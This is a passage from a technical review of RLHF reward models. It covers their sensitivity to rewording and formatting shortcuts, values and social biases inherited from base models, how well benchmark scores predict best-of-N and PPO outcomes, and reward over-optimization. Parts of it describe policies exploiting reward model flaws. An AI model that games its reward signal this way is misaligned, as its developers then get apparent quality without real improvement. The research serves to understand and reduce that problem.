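| Letters replaced by their keyboard neighbours | 91 → 87 | 88 → 82 | 85 → 84 | 92 → 90 |
| Letters replaced by identical-looking symbols | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 84 → 60 | 92 → 59 |
| Better response quoted above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91 → 82 | 92 → 83 | 87 → 44 | 95 → 81 |
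| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 98 → 91 | 97 → 83 |
| Right code labelled "bad" on every line, wrong code "good" | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 86 → 15 | 99 → 42 |

In RewardBench's mathematics items, the final answer is always in a box in the correct solution and under an "Answer" heading in the wrong one. This flaw lets a reward model score well by recognising the box. When the formats were swapped, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model lost more than 20 points, while InternLM2-20B lost none.

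The code comments also had a large effect because the models relied on the labels. When both solutions had "bad" after every line, the Skywork model stayed at 93%.

Some of the other drops may overstate the problem. Llama 3 70B wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand, so a few paraphrases may have changed which response was better. Their results for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter Gemma model are also doubtful. The model scored only 80% on the unaltered Python items, although its official score on the Reasoning group is 98.1. Different averaging can't explain that gap, so the team may have run the model incorrectly.

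To make a reward model less sensitive to wording, the team added a term to the training loss. For a response $y$ with human rating $a$ and a paraphrase $\tilde y$, the loss is

$$\big(r(x,y)-a\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

with $\alpha$ set to 10. Suppose the rating is 4, the original scores 3.8 and the paraphrase 3.0. The first term is 0.04 and the second is 6.4, so training mostly pulls the two scores together. The team trained models with and without this term on HelpSteer2 and measured accuracy before and after the transformations:

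| RewardBench group | Ordinary training | With the paraphrase term |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The extra term made the model more accurate on altered text in three of the four groups, even though the only alterations in training were paraphrases and most of the tests used other kinds. In the fourth group, safety, the ordinary model was still more accurate on altered text. The extra term also lowered accuracy on the original items by 1.7 to 5.7 points.

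### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model also inherits preferences from its base model. Christian and colleagues' word-scoring method had linked Gemma to "Love" and Llama to "Freedom", and they extended it to 54 prompts. Half asked for something good, such as the greatest thing ever, and half for something bad. They then compared how ten leading reward models ranked words from two lists compiled by psychologists. One list covers agency (individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, with words such as "friends").

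For the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for the negative prompts, as expected if they reflect values. The effect was moderate. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for Gemma-based models included five about communion and none about agency. Even for Llama-based models, the top ten included more words about communion (3.7) than about agency (2.3).

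The evidence from the second list, which covers five moral themes, is weaker. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst, which looks more like a preference for the words than for authority itself. Rankings of words about care did reverse between the two prompts, as expected, and Gemma-based models ranked these words higher when the prompt asked for the best thing.

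The same differences appear in the base models' word probabilities, even before instruction training. To find the words that most distinguish two chat models, the team calculated

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

for each word, where $p$ is now its probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama. The first factor prevents words that neither model would use from dominating the results. In all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

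Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings to see whether preference training removes the gap. With Skywork's 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. With subsets of a second dataset, ranging from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, the gap shrank as the number of pairs grew. The source of the pairs mattered little, and it took about 100,000 pairs to remove most of the gap.

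That number applies to two small models and one pair of values. Reward models built on Qwen leaned even further towards communion than those built on Gemma, and they still differed from both other families after training on 100,000 pairs. A large gap also remained between the Gemma and Llama versions of GRM after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because GRM's extra loss preserves the base model's ability to write text. The team's own runs trained only a small set of added weights, so training the whole network might remove the difference with less data. It is unclear how much of the difference remains in Skywork-Reward-V2, which was trained on 26 million pairs.

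### Text from the model's own family

These results make it plausible that a Llama-based reward model would overrate text written by Llama. A model's writing consists of words to which it assigns high probability, and reward models seem to keep some of their base model's word preferences. But the results come from one-word answers and may not hold for full responses.

ArmoRM may also favor answers from the model it was built on. It started from Llama 3 8B, which also wrote the answers that Skywork's team thought ArmoRM overrated. However, each Llama model wrote its own questions as well as the answers, and scores for different questions aren't strictly comparable.

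No one has directly measured whether the open reward models covered here score answers from their own model family higher. A good test would be to collect equally correct answers to the same questions from Llama, Gemma and Qwen, then score them with three reward models, one built on each family and all trained on the same preference pairs. If the bias exists, each reward model would rank answers from its own family higher than the other two reward models do.

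### Social bias

Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 models, including five leading reward models that they studied in depth. One of their tests, StereoSet, offers a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of a short passage. Converted from the paper's log-odds, the results for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model (version 0.2) are:

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Anti-stereotypical continuation preferred |
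|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The overall figure looks neutral only because opposite biases cancel out. All five models preferred gender stereotypes to some degree. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in the wider pool, 12 clearly preferred gender stereotypes and 12 clearly preferred occupational ones, while none clearly preferred the reverse in either category.

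A second test, WinoGender, changes only the pronoun in a sentence about someone's job. The Skywork model preferred the male version in 73% of 240 pairs, Eurus-RM-7B preferred the female version in 65%, and ArmoRM showed no clear preference. But ArmoRM had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models on StereoSet, so a model that shows no clear bias on one test may still have gender bias.

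Reward models that avoid stereotypes can also favor irrelevant text. In another comparison, InternLM2-7B preferred an irrelevant sentence to a coherent stereotypical one 56% of the time, while the other four models preferred the coherent sentence 87% to 95% of the time. The OffsetBias model behaved like InternLM2-7B, so a model that resists polished errors can still favor text that doesn't fit the context.

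These results depend heavily on the prompt. When the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, InternLM2-7B chose the coherent sentence about 87% of the time. Its overall preference for anti-stereotypical continuations also became a mild preference for stereotypical ones. On everyday moral judgements, a clearer instruction raised INF-ORM-70B's accuracy from 39.4% to 99.6%. One prompt format can therefore make a model look much more biased or much less capable than another would.

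Reward models that scored higher on RewardBench did not show less gender bias. Across 24 models, the rank correlation between RewardBench score and avoidance of gender stereotypes was −0.37, which could be due to chance. Higher-scoring models did avoid racial and religious stereotypes more, with correlations of 0.56 and 0.52 respectively. But these associations disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models within the same base-model family, so the choice of base model may matter more than the qualities RewardBench measures.

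### Evidence from trained policies

Some evidence suggests that style bias passes from the reward model to the policy. In the RM-Bench paper, Liu and colleagues compared four reward models, each trained on 60,000 examples from a different dataset, and the policies trained from them with PPO under the same settings. Policies whose reward models did better on the hard chat comparisons lost less of their score when the evaluation corrected for length and Markdown. This is suggestive at best, because there were only four policies and the datasets differ in other ways.

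Wu and colleagues used their reward models to pick the best of 64 responses. Llama 3 70B, acting as judge, preferred the choices of the model trained with the paraphrase term, which was more robust to rewording, in up to 59% of comparisons. The researchers also fine-tuned policies on the chosen responses. Among answers of nearly equal length, the policy trained on that model's choices won 52% of the time, which is within sampling error of a tie. The judge wasn't fully independent, because it had written the paraphrases used to train the reward model.

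Researchers have measured the inherited values and social biases only in the reward models themselves. Christian and colleagues infer from the top-scoring words that trained policies would differ, and Ghazaryan and Dönmez predict that best-of-N would favour irrelevant responses if the reward model avoids stereotypes too strongly, but neither team tested a policy. Reinforcement learning may pick up these biases less easily than a preference for longer responses, because a policy's responses vary in length on almost every prompt, while few prompts force a choice between freedom and love.

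A base model's values could also reach the policy through both the reward model and the KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. Malik and colleagues advise using a reward model from the same lineage as the policy for RLHF, and developers who follow that advice may get the same leanings from both sources. Training one policy twice, once with a Llama-based reward model and once with a Gemma-based one trained on the same preference pairs, would isolate the reward model's contribution. Christian and colleagues have published such matched reward models, so other researchers could run the test.

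## Whether a high benchmark rank makes for better training

Developers expect a reward model that ranks higher on a benchmark to pick better answers in best-of-N sampling, or to train a better policy. Researchers have tested this by using many reward models for the same task and comparing the results. Benchmark scores predict best-of-N results fairly well but training results poorly.

### Nine reward models, judged by chatbot users

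Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, introduced the PPE benchmark and checked it against votes on policies trained using the reward models. Nine reward models each labelled training data for the same policy, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had written 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the reward model's highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and a response from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. All nine used the same random ranks, so only their scores caused the datasets to differ.

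The team trained nine copies of the policy with DPO and put them on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous chatbots. Users cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024. The RewardBench scores below come from Skywork's papers, which cover six of the nine models.

| Reward model that labelled the data | RewardBench | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | – | 1216 |
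| Athene-RM-8B | – | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 87.6 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.0 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.4 | 1189 |
| None (the original policy) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | – | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the order of neighbouring rows is unreliable. The best policy scored 38 points above the original, which corresponds to winning about 55% of votes between the two. Four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement, including the largest and both Skywork models, which had led RewardBench.

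Across the six models with both scores, the correlation between RewardBench and Arena scores is −0.84. Frick and colleagues also found a negative relation. But they deliberately chose strong reward models, so the result doesn't suggest that a model scoring 60 on RewardBench would do better than one scoring 90.

Accuracy on PPE's own human preference pairs was the best predictor, with a correlation of up to 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the team judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories. The team suggests that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain, even when the reward model scores well on average.

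PPE had some advantages in this test. Its preference pairs and the final votes came from the same site, and 7,000 of the training prompts came from the same pool of conversations as the benchmark. Several of the paper's authors had also worked on the Athene models, which came first and second. Using DPO also limited the test, because the reward models scored only responses from the original policy. A policy trained with PPO keeps writing new responses, so it has more chances to produce ones that the reward model overrates.

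### Best-of-16 and PPO with RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 on both uses. For best-of-N, the policy Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning, factual knowledge, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models then selected the response it scored highest for each prompt. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the average test results of the responses they selected.

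The factuality part of the benchmark was the best single predictor. The mathematics part predicted results on mathematics and coding especially well, so a developer with one task in mind can learn more from the score on the matching part than from the average. The 113 models varied widely in quality, which tends to raise correlations, so the scores would predict less among models only a few points apart.

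For PPO, the team trained the same policy with each of 17 reward models and averaged each result over nine tasks. The policy scored 54.1 before training, and Tulu 3 8B DPO, which learned directly from the same preference data, scored 60.3. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but above that level, a gain of almost 19 points on RewardBench 2 made little difference. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all trained policies about as good as the DPO model, and the best of these policies slightly surpassed it.

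Some high-scoring reward models did much worse in PPO because they didn't match the training setup. The largest drops occurred when the reward model and the policy started from different models. Even a fairly close relative could fail, as when the reward model started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which descends from the same Llama base model as Tulu 3 8B. Weakening the KL penalty did not remove this drop. Results also fell when a reward model was trained only on Skywork's preference pairs and the PPO prompts came from the Tulu mixture.

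Because of these results, the team advises developers to reuse a top model's recipe instead of its checkpoint. A developer would use the published preference pairs, loss and training settings, but start the reward model from the same model as the policy and add pairs for the prompts planned for PPO. But for best-of-N, the team considers the benchmark a reasonable guide for choosing a finished reward model.

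The experiment covers only one policy, and the team reports the best checkpoint from each setup, so the results don't show any later decline. The 17 reward models also had to use the policy's tokenizer, because mixing tokenizers complicates PPO, so the test included none built on Gemma or Qwen.

### Equal accuracy, different lessons

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study reward variance, which measures how far apart the scores are for responses the policy is likely to write.

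Suppose a policy writes an excellent, a decent and a poor answer equally often, and almost never writes gibberish. Two invented scorers rank all four correctly and use the same range from −1 to 1:

| Response | Probability | Well-spread scorer | Nearly flat scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Decent | 1/3 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Poor | 1/3 | −0.20 | 0.96 |
| Gibberish | about 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
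| Reward variance | | 0.24 | 0.0003 |

In the simplest form of policy gradient, each response has an adjustable number that controls its probability. One update changes that number by the response's probability times its advantage (its score minus the average score). With a step size of 1, the well-spread scorer raises the chance of the excellent answer from 33.3% to 40.2%. The nearly flat one raises it only to 33.6%, because almost its whole range separates gibberish from everything else.

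Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance. In the example, the flat scorer's variance is 900 times smaller, so this minimum time is almost ten times longer. The problem doesn't affect best-of-N, where only the order of the scores matters and a perfectly accurate scorer is always optimal.

GRPO would treat the two scorers alike here, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. When the scores are close together, this division magnifies small differences, so with an imperfect scorer it would also magnify mistakes. The proofs cover plain policy gradient, which doesn't include this division, but the paper reports that its conclusions carry over to GRPO in practice.

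The team tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and used ArmoRM's scores as a stand-in for true quality. It trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses from Pythia itself and from the UltraFeedback dataset. It also made a flattened copy of ArmoRM, which keeps the same rankings but has smaller gaps between scores. The training algorithm was RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each response with others to the same prompt. The table shows three of the five trained models alongside the two versions of ArmoRM:

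| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Pythia's responses only | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses only | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| Flattened ArmoRM | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The flattened copy raised true quality more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes over the prompts, one of the trained reward models worked better than ArmoRM, even though ArmoRM defined true quality. After the first pass, the improvement in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.40 with accuracy averaged over both kinds of response, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy.

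These correlations come from only six scorers, the five trained models and the flattened copy. The team built the copy to be both accurate and flat, which partly explains why accuracy looks like a poor predictor of training results. Accuracy still matters in longer runs. With the trained reward models, true quality levelled off sooner than with ArmoRM and could eventually fall.

Reward variance also depends on the policy, so no single reward model can be the best for training every policy. When the team trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four downloadable reward models, the best reward model varied by policy. RM-Gemma-2B, the weakest of the four on RewardBench, had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own scores the most. But it was too inaccurate to produce the best policies.

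### Mistakes that do little harm

Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but some mistakes barely affect training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a wrong score matters little if the policy almost never writes the response, or if the score is below the policy's current average. In the second case, training usually lowers the response's probability.

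A reward model's mistake can even help training. Suppose the best response to a prompt deserves a reward of 1, a mediocre one deserves 0.8 and all others deserve −1. The policy produces the best response 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time, so its average reward is −0.62. Multiplying each probability by its advantage gives 0.016 for the best response and 0.284 for the mediocre one. With correct scores, training therefore pushes the mediocre response up about 18 times as hard as the best one, and the policy may get stuck on it. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response a low score would prevent this.

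The team turned this into a modified accuracy measure, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average. They tested it by training four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models, again with ArmoRM as the standard of quality. The modified measure usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy. But no version of accuracy reached a correlation of 0.4 with the gains, and some correlations were negative. Shang and colleagues found similar patterns when they measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 and when a GPT model judged the trained policies.

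### How the choice of test items changes the forecast

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found stronger correlations in a more controlled experiment. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, each with a different share of its training labels flipped. They used each model in turn as the "gold" standard and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared how much the gold score rose when they optimised against the substitute with how much it rose when they optimised against the gold model directly.

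Accuracy on RewardBench items had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with PPO results. The ten models differed mainly in how many wrong labels they were trained on. Released reward models also differ in their base models, data and biases, which may be why the correlations in the 2026 study are so much lower.

Wen and colleagues then changed the test items to see which ones gave the best forecasts:

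- The quality of the responses mattered more than which model wrote them. For best-of-N, the most useful pairs compared a middling response with a poor one. For PPO, they compared an excellent response with a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring text.
- Matching the subject helped in best-of-N. Accuracy on mathematics items had a correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics, while accuracy on coding items managed only 0.24. For PPO, even mathematics accuracy barely predicted mathematics results, at 0.15.
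- Rewording the test prompts hardly affected the best-of-N forecasts, but the PPO forecasts got worse as the team reworded more of them.
- Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlations slightly, from about 0.64 to between 0.65 and 0.69 for most measures. With a fixed annotation budget, the extra responses brought no significant benefit for PPO.

Most RewardBench items are pairs in which one response is clearly worse, so the benchmark is a better test of reward models for best-of-N than for PPO. A test for PPO would need more pairs in which both responses are good.

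### Over-optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied over-optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by training against one reward model and treating another as the gold standard. Wen and colleagues used the same design to test whether two reward models with equal accuracy are equally safe to optimize against.

In the mildest form of the problem, the reward model's score is the true quality plus random noise. If the noise varies as much as the quality does, the reward model ranks 75% of pairs correctly, and selecting for high scores raises true quality by only half as much as it raises the score. At 90% accuracy, it raises true quality by about 90% as much. In both cases, true quality keeps rising with the score.

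Systematic errors are more dangerous, because optimising harder turns up more of the responses that the reward model overrates, and real quality can fall. Wen and colleagues saw both patterns in best-of-N sampling. With one gold model, quality hardly dropped as the number of samples grew, but with another it declined for nearly all the proxy reward models, even though their accuracy was similar. A developer therefore can't tell from accuracy alone when to stop optimising.

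Best-of-N limits the damage because it can't move far from the original policy. The KL divergence between the selected responses and the policy's usual ones is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is 1.8 for 16 samples and 2.5 for 32. Doubling the number of samples never adds more than about 0.7. PPO has no such ceiling unless the developer imposes one through the KL penalty or stops early.

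Even 32 samples can be too many for a weak reward model. Frick and colleagues found that many open reward models picked worse solutions on a Python programming test as the number of samples grew. InternLM2-7B-Reward scored the correct program higher in only 44% of pairs, so more samples gave it more chances to pick a wrong one. Yet training with the same reward model produced one of the better chat policies in the Arena experiment.

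Newer models do better on these tests. Liu and colleagues at Skywork tested their eight V2 reward models with best-of-N sampling on five subjects from PPE. Results kept improving with more samples in every case except the 1.7-billion-parameter model on graduate-level science questions. These are the developer's own results, and over-optimization is mildest in best-of-N.

### Policies trained with Skywork-Reward-V2

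Liu and colleagues also used their old and new reward models to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with reinforcement learning, then tested the resulting policies on four chat benchmarks. The last two columns show average scores across those benchmarks.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of seven reward benchmarks | Llama policy | Qwen policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | – | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
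| Skywork 8B, version 0.2 | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Skywork Gemma 2 27B, version 0.2 | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |
| None (the official chat model) | – | – | 40.2 | 51.2 |

For both policies, the results follow the order of the reward models' seven-benchmark averages exactly. RewardBench alone would have ranked the V2 Qwen3 4B model behind the older Gemma model. Both policies slightly surpassed their official chat versions when trained with the best V2 model. Training with the older 8-billion-parameter model improved the Qwen policy but made the Llama policy worse than supervised fine-tuning alone.

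The results also complicate the advice about matching lineages. A Gemma-based reward model trained the Llama policy better than an older Llama-based one did, and the Llama-based V2 model gave the best results for Qwen. A large enough advantage in judgement can apparently outweigh a mismatch. But the comparison involves only four reward models, all from Skywork, which chose the prompts from its own preference data. Those prompts may have suited its reward models, much as the Tulu prompts suited Tulu-trained ones. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores.

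Skywork's human evaluation measured how often reward models agreed with people's judgements, so it doesn't show whether people preferred the policies trained with them. The Qwen3 4B model agreed with people 75.6% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o, and the 1.7B model agreed 71.0% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o. The 1.7B model beats GPT-4o by almost five points on the seven-benchmark average, so that average overstates how well the model agrees with the people Skywork asked.

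### What to check before using a reward model

The useful checks depend on the job, and most need only a few hundred of the developer's own prompts:

- For best-of-N, a developer can start with the benchmark section closest to the task. The next step is to sample 32 responses per prompt from the actual policy and plot real quality against N. If the curve bends down at 8, the system should use fewer than 8 samples.
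- For labelling DPO data, agreement with the intended users matters most. Developers should look at the weakest category as well as the average, and compare the lengths of chosen and rejected responses.
- For PPO or GRPO, the test pairs should come from the policy itself and include pairs of good responses. The developer should also check how far apart the scores are within each group of responses. Short runs with two or three candidate reward models are safer than trusting a ranking, and one candidate should start from the same model as the policy.
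- During any reinforcement learning run, a separate measure of quality should decide when to stop. People are the best judges. A second reward model is a poor substitute if it shares training data with the first.
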